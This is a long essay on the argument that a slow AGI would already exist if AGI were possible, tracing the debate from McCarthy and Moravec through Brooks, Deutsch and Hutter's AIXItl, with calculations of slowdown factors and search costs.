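# The argument that a slow AI would already exist if AI were possible

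## The argument, premise by premise

The slow-version argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. It starts from the fact that a slow computer can run the same programs as a fast one but takes longer. So if some program could make a fast computer of the future as capable as a person, the same program should run on a computer of today, only very slowly. The machine might need a month for a question that a person answers in a minute, but the answer would be just as good. People who make the argument then point out that nobody has seen such a machine. Some infer that AGI is impossible, while others infer only that computing speed is not what researchers are missing.

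In numbered form:

1. If AGI is achievable, some computer program produces it.
2. Any universal computer with enough memory can run that program, only more slowly.
3. Existing computers have enough memory.
4. If a slow version could run, somebody would have built one.
5. Nobody has seen one.

Taken at face value, the five premises rule out AGI. Premises 1 to 3 imply that if AGI is achievable, a slow version could already be running somewhere. By premise 4, if one could be running then one would be, but by premise 5 none is. Anyone who thinks AGI is possible therefore has to reject a premise or interpret one as a weaker claim than it appears to be.

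### What the premises mean

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since a computer does nothing except carry out programs. It also covers designs that do not look like programs, such as a new kind of brain-like circuit, because people can program a computer to simulate any kind of machine, as the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). But premise 1 does not imply that anybody has the program. The program exists in the same sense as a prime number with a trillion digits, which certainly exists although nobody has written one down. In a system that learns, the program also includes a great many internal numbers that no programmer chose. Training sets those numbers by computing them from data before anyone uses the system, so nobody can have such a program until somebody has done the training.

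Premise 2 rests on universality. A universal computer is a machine that can carry out any program, given enough time and memory, and practically every laptop, phone and server is one. Multiplication is a small example of carrying out a program. To multiply 347 by 28 on paper, a clerk works out 8 × 347 = 2,776, then 20 × 347 = 6,940, and adds the two to get 9,716. The clerk doesn't need to understand why this works, because the rules determine every digit. If the clerk takes thirty seconds and a computer takes thirty billionths of a second, the computer is a billion times faster, but both get 9,716 because they follow the same rules.

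Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes digital computers as machines meant to do whatever a human clerk could do with a book of fixed rules and unlimited paper. The clerk can do a different job by following a different book. Likewise, a single digital computer with the right rules can mimic any other machine that moves in jumps from one definite state to the next. So, "considerations of speed apart", a new kind of calculation doesn't require a new machine.

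The useful measure of speed here is the slowdown factor, which is how many times longer a task takes on one machine than on another, or than it takes a person. Turing gave an early example when he wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned in the nineteenth century but never finished, would have been about 100 times slower than the electronic machine then working at Manchester. A job that took an hour at Manchester would have taken the Engine about four days. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in elementary operations. It differs from speed, because a program can use the same compute on two machines and still take an hour on one and four days on the other.

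The slowdown factors in arguments about AGI are much larger. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) compared human eyesight with a PDP-10, the laboratory computer he used. He estimated that the visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as sharpening edges, to a million-pixel image every second, and that the PDP-10 would need 160 seconds for one of them. The slowdown factor is therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, and the machine would need eighteen and a half days to do one second of seeing. Moravec then cut the figure to about 100,000, reasoning that a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. McCarthy replied within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), with a challenge to go ahead and do it slowly.

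Premise 3 deals with memory separately from speed because a shortage of memory stops a computation, as when a clerk runs out of paper, whereas slowness only delays it. Moravec's estimate of 160 seconds came with the proviso "if storage constraints permitted it". The proviso mattered because, by his own description, the PDP-10 had 2<sup>18</sup> memory locations, about 262,000, for an image of a million pixels. Turing likewise listed adequate storage, sufficient speed and a suitable program as separate requirements for a computer to pass for a person in conversation. By his count, a hundred sheets of paper filled with digits held about as much as three Manchester machines.

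Estimates of how much memory an AI needs vary widely, because nobody has the program it would run. Turing guessed that a computer with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, or about 125 megabytes, could fool an average questioner fairly often over five minutes, which is a much lower bar than AGI. Anders Sandberg, commenting in 1998 on a later paper by Moravec, put the capacity of the whole brain at around 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, 800,000 times Turing's figure. An ordinary laptop has far more memory than Turing's figure but far less than Sandberg's.

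Premise 4 claims that someone would have taken an opportunity to build a slow AGI. The paper Sandberg was commenting on, Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives a reason to doubt this. Moravec thought the best experimental supercomputers of the day could do a few million MIPS (million instructions per second) and that matching a person would take about 100 million. The slowdown factor was thus only a few dozen, so a supercomputer with the right program could have done an hour of human thinking in a day or two. He still expected nobody to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one imitation human when real humans were plentiful and cheap.

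In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pressed Moravec on this point, asking whether progress was held back by the computer on the typical researcher's desk or by the largest one any researcher could get. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a supercomputer, that most supercomputers were being used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and that McCarthy and others had taught their students that such power was unnecessary. Another commentator, David Villa, defended something very like premise 4. He wrote that it would be worth spending twenty million dollars simply to prove human-level AI possible, since far more is spent on testing theories of particle physics. Moravec answered that almost nobody with money expected a result. That seems a fair description of 1998, and it means that premise 4 could be weak in one decade and much stronger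 in another, as budgets and expectations change.

Premise 5 is an observation made at a particular time, so anyone who uses it later has to check that it still holds. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, looked back on thirty years of better computers and found human performance in most areas "as elusive as ever". An observer might also miss a slow AI. At a slowdown factor of 1.6 million, the machine would need three years for a question that takes a person one minute, and a visitor who came by after a week would see no sign of intelligence.

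### Two conclusions from one list

Moravec described the two usual conclusions in *Ripples and Puddles*, a 2000 essay for the website Edge. Many critics, he wrote, think that computers are already enormously powerful and that universal computation must therefore lack some principle of the human mind. Some AI researchers hold what he called a related view, that the hardware is sufficient but unsolved conceptual problems stand in the way. This section calls these the impossibility conclusion and the missing-ideas conclusion. They contradict each other and depend on different assumptions, although they sound like stronger and weaker versions of the same thought.

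The difference comes from premise 4, which claims that somebody would have found a program for AGI by now if one existed, and that anybody who had the program would have run it, however slowly. The argument needs both claims to conclude that AGI is impossible. Without the first, the program might exist without anybody having found it yet, which would also explain why there is no slow AGI.

In *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!*, a short piece for an advocacy site that defends human exceptionalism, Marks (2018) argues from universality alone that AI is impossible. The simple machine that Turing imagined in the 1930s could in principle do anything today's fastest computers do, so Marks concludes that bigger and faster computers "are not going to start creating new ideas". Universality does imply that if no slow computer *can* create new ideas, no fast one can either. But the historical record shows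 only that slow computers *have not* done so, and universality does not imply that they cannot. Marks mentions algorithmic information theory (the study of how short a program can be and still produce a given output) as the source of the limit, without showing how the limit follows.

The conclusion that the ideas are missing does not depend on the claim about finding. If anybody who had the program would have run it, and nobody has run it, then nobody has it. But to conclude also that speed is not the problem requires two assumptions that the five premises do not establish. The first is that AGI is possible. The second is that faster computers would be of little help in finding the program. If they would help a lot, the ideas may be missing because nobody has had machines fast enough to arrive at them.

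McCarthy accepted one conclusion and rejected the other. In 2007 he wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". The same article mentions people who say that AI must be impossible because it has not reached human level by now, a view McCarthy plainly did not share. He was less firm on whether speed helps the search. In his 1976 comments he warned that the ideas of the time might fail even with a billion times the processing power, but he also conceded that the shortest path to AI may well include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted.

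Walsh (2016) combined the views similarly in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He argued that speed alone does not bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. But he expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years and granted that faster computers would help people build them.

It is also possible to reject both conclusions, as Moravec did. His 1998 paper argues that the performance of AI systems tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. A forum post, *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, makes the obvious objection that people who forecast this way very rarely try to show why an AI would suddenly emerge once a computer had the memory or speed of a brain. Moravec's own case was strongest for the senses. He called it "preposterous" to think existing hardware was enough for sight and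 hearing, and estimated in *Ripples and Puddles* that matching the brain would take about a million of the personal computers of the time. That is a good reason to expect no robot that keeps up with its surroundings. It doesn't count against premise 2, because a believer in the slow-version argument has already granted the delay and would accept a machine that took 114 years over an hour's thought. If the factor of a million matters to the argument, it must be because of how it affects the people trying to write the program.

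### The feedback reply

The main answer to the slow-version argument, here called the feedback reply, is that someone has to find a program for AGI before anyone can run it. Researchers find such programs through many trials, each a cycle of changing a program, running it and learning from the result. On slow machines, the results take too long for anyone to complete enough trials in a useful time.

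The reply disputes premise 4, that somebody would have built a slow version. Someone can make this reply and still accept that the program exists, that an old computer with enough memory could run it, and that nobody has seen this happen. The reply also challenges the missing-ideas conclusion, because it treats speed as one of the things that produce ideas. In a learning system, a single trial may include a whole training run, so the slowdown factor applies to every attempt as well as to the finished system.

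Moravec made the core of this reply in 1976, when he wrote that more processing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and that the results would often suggest improvements. He did not quantify this. In 1998 Hanson asked him how many steps of trial and error AI would need, what resources each would require, and how the number of steps would vary with the number of researchers. Without at least rough answers, the reply is only a reason why a slow AGI *might* be missing.

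"Who has made the argument, from McCarthy's 1976 note onwards" gives the history of the two conclusions and who drew each. "What counts as a slow version of an intelligent system" covers premises 2, 3 and 5. "Being able to run a program and having it" covers the step from premise 1 to premise 4. "Why finding a program takes fast trials" tests premise 4 on numbers, and "What slow prototypes and current AI research show about trial speed" tests it on cases. "What the absence of a slow system is evidence for" returns to premise 5 and covers how much anyone can infer from it.

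## Who has made the argument, from McCarthy's 1976 note onwards

McCarthy's 1976 note is a clear early example of arguing from the absence of a slow AI. McCarthy was Moravec's advisor at Stanford, and both thought AGI was possible, but they disagreed about whether researchers lacked computing power or ideas. Most people who have taken up the question since have split the same way.

### McCarthy's challenge

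Moravec reached his slowdown factor of 1.6 million in three steps. He started with the time needed for one simple operation, such as subtracting the average brightness of the area around each point of a picture from that point. A carefully written program on the PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to do this to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A picture with a million points is about sixteen times larger, so it would take 160 seconds.

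Next he estimated how many such operations the brain applies to each image. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, so he assumed a thousand operations per image. He also assumed that the eye handles ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second.

The thousand operations are the weakest part of the estimate. Moravec assumed that the cortex works as hard as the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He got his number from a thickness and couldn't have listed the operations. A separate estimate, based on 40 billion neurons that could each switch on or off a thousand times a second, also put the brain about a million times ahead of the PDP-10. But it also assumes that the brain uses its neurons efficiently, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

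McCarthy accepted the numbers for the sake of argument but dropped the requirement to process images as fast as the eye does. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 should be able to process one image fully in about 44 hours. He expected the newer KL-10 to do it in 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. He concluded that the brute-force solution "should be demonstrable" and pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

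McCarthy could have made the challenge harder. Moravec had already cut his factor sixteenfold to allow for skipped work, and McCarthy thought the reduction should be even larger, but he left it out of his calculation. Had he included it, the PDP-10 would have needed less than three hours per image.

The challenge works well against one sentence in Moravec's essay, where he wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only the available machines made them impractical. McCarthy called the first claim "simply false". If anybody had known a brute-force program for seeing, two days on a PDP-10 would have been enough to show it working on a single photograph. Nobody had shown this, so presumably nobody knew such a program. Faster machines might still have helped somebody find one.

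McCarthy was using the argument against the importance of speed, and he did not take the missing demonstration as evidence against AI. In the same note he wrote that the computers of the time could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough.

McCarthy held this position for decades. In 1987, he wrote that AI had conceptual problems "not even formulated", and that he could only say human-level programs would take "between 5 and 500 years". He compared this with the hundred years between Mendel's work on heredity and the genetic code. In 2007, he stated as a general rule that whenever a computer uses a lot of computation to do as well as people, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently.

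That rule assumes that an efficient method exists. If people recognise a face by doing trillions of small operations in their heads, a computer that does just as many isn't making up for anybody's ignorance. Moravec used his estimate to try to show that the brain works this way, so McCarthy's rule assumes part of what they disagreed about.

### Moravec's reply in the same essay

Moravec's essay, which McCarthy was criticising, already contained the feedback reply. Besides the remark about comparing rival schemes by experiment, Moravec gave a short theory of why invention takes trials. He thought that biological evolution and human technology both work by trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining successes. The time needed to find the best arrangement of many parts all at once grows exponentially with the number of parts. Designing smaller pieces first and then joining them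 is much faster, although the result is usually less efficient.

For example, a design with twenty parts and two options for each has 1,048,576 possible arrangements. Someone who can test four groups of five parts separately has only 4 × 32 = 128 arrangements to try, plus the work of fitting the groups together. But this reduction depends on testing each group, and for a computer program that means running it.

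Moravec compared the situation with early aeroplanes. He wrote that flight with too little power for the weight is "heartbreakingly difficult", giving Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example, whereas with enough power even a shingle will fly. Designers can refine the aerodynamics best once they have some experience with poor aeroplanes. But the comparison is flawed, and a believer in the slow-version argument could point out that an underpowered aeroplane stays on the ground, while an underpowered computer still finishes the calculation. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why nobody has seen a slow AGI, but it does explain why one might be hard to develop, since designers need to see poor versions work in order to learn from them.

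In a less noticeable passage of the essay, Moravec directly discusses a slow version of a machine. He was proposing a computer made of up to a million linked processors, and he considered simulating it on a conventional computer first but thought this would be "next to useless". The simulated machine would have more memory than the conventional computer, which would constantly have to fetch data from disks. The simulation would be so slow that people could try only a few trivial things. He preferred to build a moderate-sized version and expected the first few to contain mistakes that would become apparent with use. McCarthy's note does not mention this passage, although it is probably the essay's best answer to his challenge.

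Moravec also explained why 44 hours was optimistic for someone still looking for the program. His 160 seconds assumed a tightly written program and a PDP-10 with no other users. By his estimates, sharing the machine slowed each user's program by a factor of ten, and using a convenient interpreted language could slow it by another factor of a hundred. Together, these would have turned 44 hours into about five years. Tighter code could recover that time, but it takes longer to write, and a researcher who expects to discard most attempts would rather not spend months polishing each one.

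Moravec ends the essay by complaining that many influential people in AI wanted the field to resemble theoretical physics, so that the main task would be to find the laws of intelligence, and building the machine would then be trivial. He asks what state space travel would be in if the rocket pioneers had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. This is a caricature of McCarthy, given his concession about faster machines, but it identifies their disagreement, which was about whether understanding comes before working machines or results from them.

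### Moravec's later versions

Moravec made the argument again over the next three decades, adding mostly history. In the 1978 version, he gave an example from his work on a camera-guided vehicle, where testing one change to the program could take hours and some promising ideas would have needed days or weeks per run.

By 1998, Moravec was making a broader claim about the whole field. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. The AI centres of the 1950s had some of the largest computers then available, which provided a good fraction of a MIPS. Later funders paid for medium-sized machines, so the PDP-10s of the 1970s gave researchers just under 1 MIPS. In the 1980s many groups bought a Vax for $100,000, and then individual researchers got Sun-3 workstations for about $10,000.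 Each provided about 1 MIPS. The field was getting more computers at lower prices, but not faster ones. Chess was the main visible exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

In *The relationship between matter and life* (2001), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a similar account of a shorter period. He wrote that from about 1975 into the early 1990s, the gains in computing went into giving every user a computer. The price fell by a factor of a thousand, while the power available to each scientist changed little. If Moravec and Brooks are right, the disappointing AI research of those decades mostly tested one computing speed, however many people took part.

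Moravec thought the main reason was money, but he also blamed habit and "a lingering opinion that the early machines really should have been powerful enough", which was McCarthy's opinion. If that opinion discouraged people from asking for faster computers, it helped prevent anyone from showing that it was wrong.

The 1998 paper also gives a rough limit on how slow a useful experiment can be. Vision programs running at 10 MIPS could find objects in a cluttered scene in an hour or so, and Moravec estimated that the right amount of power for the task was 10,000 MIPS. So people had built versions of one part of vision that were about a thousand times too slow. He had no data on greater slowdowns because "research careers are too short, and computer memories too small". By his estimate of 100 million MIPS for a whole person, a 10-MIPS machine would need about four months to do one second of human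 thinking, so a researcher could run about two minutes of it in a forty-year career.

All of this depends on his estimate of how much power a person's abilities require, which kept rising. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave an account of the changes:

| Time of the estimate | Operations per second to match a person | What he expected to provide them |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked processors, after a ten-year effort costing a few billion dollars |
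| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

The last increase came from scaling up the retina by brain volume instead of by the number of neurons. An estimate that changes tenfold with that choice is not very solid, and someone on McCarthy's side could fairly ask why it should explain anything. Moravec recalled that robots began to do things like driving long distances at speed once researchers had about 100 MIPS in the mid-1990s. He would expect this if slow computers had been holding them back, although it's hard to separate the effect of faster machines from the effect of what people had learned about programming robots in the meantime.

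In the 2004 account he also recalled that McCarthy's position was the orthodox view in the 1970s, and he repeated a joke from the time that human-level AI still needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". He wrote that the growing computer in his own plan for a million processors would have been "a platform to evolve the algorithms", which is a shorter version of the feedback reply from 1976.

### Slow minds and infinitely fast computers

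The question came up in almost its present form in an email discussion in April 2000. Mike Linksvayer had heard people say that the computers of the day lacked both the storage and the speed for AI. He understood the point about storage, but asked why an intelligent program on "glacially slow hardware" couldn't just be really slow. He didn't claim that AI was impossible. Billy Brown answered that in theory it could, but that nobody would have any use for a human-level AI running a million times slower than a person.

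In *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* (2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with Brown. He argued that a mind that slow could still rewrite its own code and would run faster on next year's hardware. It might also persuade IBM or another funder to pay for more machines, and its makers would know they had solved the problem of intelligence.

The suggestion about rewriting code seems wrong at that speed, since an eight-hour day of programming would take about 900 years. The other suggestions are more plausible, because a ten-second answer would take under four months and a few good answers might well be enough to convince a funder. This supports the half of premise 4 that says anybody who had the program would run it, but Yudkowsky gave no reason to think anybody would have found the program on such hardware.

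An earlier message, *Infinitely fast computer*, from October 1996, asked readers to imagine a computer with unlimited memory that does every calculation instantly, and say how hard it would be to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. It asked whether a typical programmer could do it or whether it would take a team, and how long they would need. Anyone who thinks it would still take decades must believe that ideas are scarce. McCarthy gave a finite version of the same answer when he doubted that the ideas of 1976 would be enough even with a billion times the processing power.

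In the thought experiment, trials are limited only by the time people spend writing programs and judging the results. So a programmer who expects to succeed with the infinite machine might do so by testing thousands of bad designs, without starting from a good idea. That would support the feedback reply as much as the view that only the finished program needs speed.

### Brooks and Deutsch on what is missing

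In 2001, Brooks asked why computer models of intelligence and of living things never worked as well as the originals. He considered four possible explanations: a few parameters were wrong, the models were too simple, there still wasn't enough computing power, or people were missing something that nobody had yet imagined.

Brooks thought the first explanation unlikely for a reason that resembles premise 4. If the right settings were close by, he expected that "someone would have stumbled by now" on a combination that worked much better than the rest. One of his examples was that artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, might work better with five layers of units than with the usual three. Networks with many more than five layers later became the standard way to recognise objects in images. Adding layers was not enough on its own, because researchers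 also needed better training methods, much more data and much faster chips. Still, the example shows that it is risky to assume people would already have found a solution if one existed.

Brooks took seriously the possibility that more computing power would be enough, and did not use this reasoning against it. His evidence was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that the essential ideas were already in place in MacHack, a 1965 program that could examine only a few thousand moves a second, while Deep Blue examined 200 million. Kasparov said that Deep Blue played as though it had a plan, although it was essentially the same kind of program as the ones he had played in the late 1980s.

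Chess therefore offers a small-scale test of the slow-version argument. At 4,000 moves a second, a search that took Deep Blue three minutes would have taken about three and a half months, and a forty-move game would have taken eleven years. Anyone who argued around 1970 that computers could never play championship chess, because nobody had seen one do it slowly, would have been wrong. Moravec credited the progress in chess mostly to faster search, but also to a handful of good ideas found by trial and error, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. Programmers could not have made those improvements to the program at one game every eleven years, so anyone looking for a slow championship program around 1970 would have had trouble finding one.

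Brooks's fourth explanation comes closest to the missing-ideas conclusion. He compared AI researchers to scientists in an isolated society who find a working computer but have no notion of computation. He suspected that the scientists would have to reinvent the notion before they could explain the machine, although a good late-nineteenth-century mathematician could have learned it in a few days. The missing idea in AI might be just as unsurprising once somebody had it. A year later, in *Beyond Computation* (2002), Brooks asked whether computation alone could describe what goes on inside living systems. If it could not, premise 1 would be in doubt, but he raised this only as a possibility and did not base it on the absence of a slow AI.

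The physicist David Deutsch was more definite in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, arguing that AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a universal computer with enough time and memory to imitate anything a physical object does, and a brain is a physical object. He also thought that the field had made no progress towards AGI in its six decades. He concluded from these two premises, which the slow-version argument also uses, that people lack an idea needed to build AGI.

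Deutsch relied on an account of what programs could not do. Deutsch (2019) wrote that our ancestors before modern humans could imitate new and complex behaviour by guessing its purpose, which no present AI could do. He argued that updating probabilities only helps to choose between guesses or refine them, so something else, which he called creativity, has to produce them. In the 2012 essay he also suggested that the missing information must be fairly small, because it has to fit into the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

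Readers objected to both points in a forum thread, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. One replied that humans might need four abilities, three of which chimpanzees already have, so the fourth would be of little use to a computer that lacks the other three. Another argued that creativity is just search, because a program can generate hypotheses at random and test them against the data, and that making this efficient is a problem of engineering, not philosophy. In an exchange much like the one between Moravec and McCarthy, a third answered that calling creativity "just search" is as unhelpful as calling dark matter "just physics".

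Deutsch's account of guessing also gives some support to the feedback reply. He wrote that any ability based on guessing needs a way to correct the guesses, because most of them will be wrong at first. Researchers looking for a program for AGI are guessing too, and running a program is one of the main ways to find out that a guess is wrong. Deutsch could reply that criticism on paper would eliminate most bad guesses without a computer. That might be true for ideas as general as his, but it is less plausible for a design with thousands of interacting details.

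### The impossibility version

None of these people used the absence of a slow AGI to conclude that AGI is impossible. The closest example is a remark in McCarthy's 2007 article that "various people" infer that AI is impossible because it hasn't been achieved yet. He didn't say whether they had slow computers in mind or were only responding to the delay. In the same answer he named three critics with other objections: John Searle, who thought the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine incoherent; Hubert Dreyfus, who said that AI is impossible; and Joseph Weizenbaum, who found the idea immoral.

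Marks comes close to the argument in his 2018 piece, but he reasons from universality, not from the fact that no slow AGI has appeared. No well-known author seems to have defended the whole inference in print. It may be common in conversation, since its opponents mention it as something people say, but Moravec didn't name the "many critics" he described in 2000.

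## What counts as a slow version of an intelligent system

Premise 2 claims that an old computer could run an AGI program slowly, and premise 5 claims that nobody has seen a slow AGI. But people use "slow" to mean three different things, and the argument is much stronger for some of these meanings than for others.

Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through 30 towns. A good route-planning program finds it quickly on a new computer. The same program on a computer a thousand times slower is a delayed program, which finds the same route but takes a thousand times as long. A wasteful program would check every possible route. It is only a few lines long and certain to succeed, but there are about 4.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> routes, so at a billion routes a second it would need about 140 trillion years. A weaker program might always go to the nearest town it hasn't visited yet. It finishes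 almost at once, but its route is usually too long, and running it for longer would not shorten it.

The wasteful program, which checks every route, works differently from the good one, so it is not just the good one run slowly. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an online essay on whether hard computing problems will limit AI, mentions that people have solved route problems with up to 85,900 towns. Nobody could have solved a problem that large by checking every route.

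### The same program on a slower machine

Premise 2 is most convincing for tasks without a deadline. A proof of a theorem is still correct if it arrives late. A program that would find the proof in an hour on a fast machine would need about six weeks on a machine a thousand times slower, and mathematicians have waited much longer than that for proofs.

Catching a ball is different because a ball thrown across a garden arrives in about a second. If a program needs that second at normal speed to work out where to put the hand, then with Moravec's slowdown factor of 1.6 million it would finish eighteen days after the ball had landed. Conversation is somewhere in between. A reply that normally takes two seconds would take 33 minutes with a slowdown factor of 1,000, which is fine by email but too slow for a telephone call. With a factor of 1.6 million, each reply would take 37 days.

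Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, analysed what speed does to intelligence by changing the speeds of an agent (anything that observes and acts) and its environment separately. If both change by the same factor, they interact exactly as before, and without an outside clock nobody could tell the difference. If only the agent slows down, the effect is the same as speeding up the world around it. Hutter thought this need not make the agent stupider, since it receives more information for each action it takes, provided it has enough compute to process the information. The verdict also depends on which clock one uses:

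| Change | By the environment's clock | By the agent's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down the agent, or speed up the environment | Less intelligent decisions | Better informed but less carefully reasoned decisions |
| Speed up the agent, or slow down the environment | More intelligent decisions | More carefully reasoned but less well informed decisions |

Whether a slow program misses a deadline depends on how fast its surroundings change. A slow robot program could catch a ball in a simulated garden that ran equally slowly. McCarthy avoided the deadline by asking for a program to process one photograph in 44 hours, since a photograph doesn't change in the meantime. With such adjustments, premise 2 can still hold for many physical tasks, although simulating the garden also uses compute, which a slow machine has little of. They help less with conversation, because nobody can slow down a human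 partner, and simulating one well enough would require the program people are looking for.

A deadline can also make a slow program look like a weak one. Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which always have some answer ready and improve it for as long as they run. On a slow machine, such a program may have only a poor answer by the deadline, even if it would find a good one given more time. The chess program MacHack had to play at the speed of its human opponents, so its slowness looked to them like weak play.

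This makes premise 5 harder to check. To find a slow AGI, someone has to run a program without a deadline and wait, and hardly anyone does this with a program that seems bad. Waiting doesn't always help, either. Hutter wrote that, with unlimited compute, some algorithms find perfect answers to simple, well-defined problems but usually stop improving on realistic learning problems before they reach the best possible answer.

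### A program that tries every program

The program that checks every route has a counterpart for intelligence as a whole. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) defines an ideal agent, which Hutter later named AIXI. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and weights each one, halving the weight for every extra bit of length. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across this weighted mixture.

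No computer can run AIXI, however much time it has. A program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's choice, but nobody could ever be sure it had settled. AIXI is therefore not a program, so Premise 2 doesn't apply to it.

Hutter also designed a version that a computer can run, called AIXI*tl*, where *l* limits the length of a program in bits and *t* limits the number of steps it may take in each cycle. The basic idea is to run every program within these limits and use the best output. As Hutter pointed out, that idea is old, and the difficult part is deciding which output is best. The obvious measure is the reward that the agent can expect if it follows a given program from then on, but no computer can calculate this exactly. So AIXI*tl* requires each program to output its own estimate of that reward, and only accepts programs that provably never overestimate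 it.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter's longer account, gives the procedure in nine steps, which come to this:

1. Write out every string of a chosen length *l<sub>P</sub>* and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than *l*.
3. Change the remaining programs so that any that hasn't finished a cycle after *t* steps has to stop, with a rating of zero.
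4. Run them all on everything that has happened so far.
5. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest rating.
6. Read the new observation and reward, and go back to step 4.

Each cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps, because there are about 2<sup>*l*</sup> programs to run. If *l* is 1,000, programs can be up to 125 bytes long, about the length of a short sentence, and there are about 10<sup>301</sup> of them. If a computer takes one second to run each program for *t* steps, a cycle takes 10<sup>301</sup> seconds, or about 3 × 10<sup>293</sup> years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years old. A computer a trillion times faster would still take about 3 × 10<sup>281</sup> years. A program that is supposed to do all human intellectual work would probably need far more than 125 bytes. If programs can be up to one megabyte long, the number of programs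 to run has about 2.4 million digits.

Checking the proofs takes even longer. The set-up time is on the order of *l<sub>P</sub>*<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>*l<sub>P</sub>*</sup>, and a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. With proofs of 10,000 bits, the machine would need about 10<sup>3,018</sup> operations before its first action.

Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that is no longer than *l*, needs no more than *t* steps per cycle, and has a proof of length *l<sub>P</sub>* or less that its self-rating is never too high. This means that the rating AIXI*tl* acts on is always at least as high as the rating the program would have given itself. These ratings are lower bounds on average reward over Hutter's weighted mixture of possible worlds, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXI*tl* does better than the program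 in any particular world, including the real one.

The proof requirement also excludes programs that might be very good. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concedes that a program might make good decisions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them with a high rating, or that its ratings might be valid but lack a short enough proof. Nobody knows how to prove a useful bound of this kind for a large neural network, so AIXI*tl* would exclude one even if it did human-level work. Hutter also wrote that if some machine outperforms human intelligence, then AIXI*tl* will too, apart from a very large constant factor in time, but this is true only if the machine meets the conditions of the theorem.

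The theorem only compares AIXI*tl* with programs that may or may not exist, so it doesn't show that AGI is possible. But if a suitable AGI program does exist, then a slow version exists too, and people already know how to write it. AIXI*tl* is a short program whose length grows only with the logarithm of the limits. Somebody could start it on a laptop today and claim that premise 5 had become false, but the laptop would wear out before it finished checking proofs, so nobody would see any sign of intelligence.

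Premise 3, about memory, also has a problem if the procedure is run as Hutter describes it. Each program keeps its working notes from one cycle to the next, so there would be 10<sup>301</sup> sets of notes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The machine could instead run the programs one at a time, start each from the beginning in every cycle, and remember only the best answer so far. This would take even more time, but it would fit on an ordinary computer for modest values of *t*.

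A slow version of this kind therefore doesn't help anyone who wants an AGI. The salesman knows how to write a program that finds his route, but he still doesn't know the route. Similarly, someone who has AIXI*tl* still doesn't know which program is intelligent. Hutter acknowledged this in 2000, when he wrote that he seemed to have "transferred the AI problem just to a different level". In 2007 he wrote that removing the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> without losing generality would almost certainly be very difficult. He still considered reducing AI to questions about computation an achievement, which seems fair for a theory.

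The lack of a visible result is also not evidence against a slow intelligent system. Nobody has seen a perfect chess player, although it is easy to describe a program that would play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. Hutter thought there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect player for chess, but probably not for Go. Perfect moves in Go exist even if no machine can be built to find them.

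### A program that waiting won't improve

A program that always predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's takes a billionth of a second, and its forecasts wouldn't improve if it ran for a year. Walsh adapted another example from the computer scientist and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. A dog that thought a million times faster than normal would have plenty of time to study a chessboard between moves, but it still wouldn't know that it was playing a game.

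Walsh reasoned that human intelligence depends on many things besides speed, including years of experience and training, and that a higher clock speed may not substitute for them. Hutter's analysis gives this some support, since speeding up only the dog gives it more time to think about each observation but no more observations. Hutter also wrote that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, even if nobody can say exactly why.

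The slow-version argument is sound when it is applied to a particular program. If a program has enough memory and no deadline, and still gives bad answers when it finishes, it will give the same bad answers on a faster machine. Running it slowly is therefore a good test of that program, but not of programs that nobody has written or trained yet.

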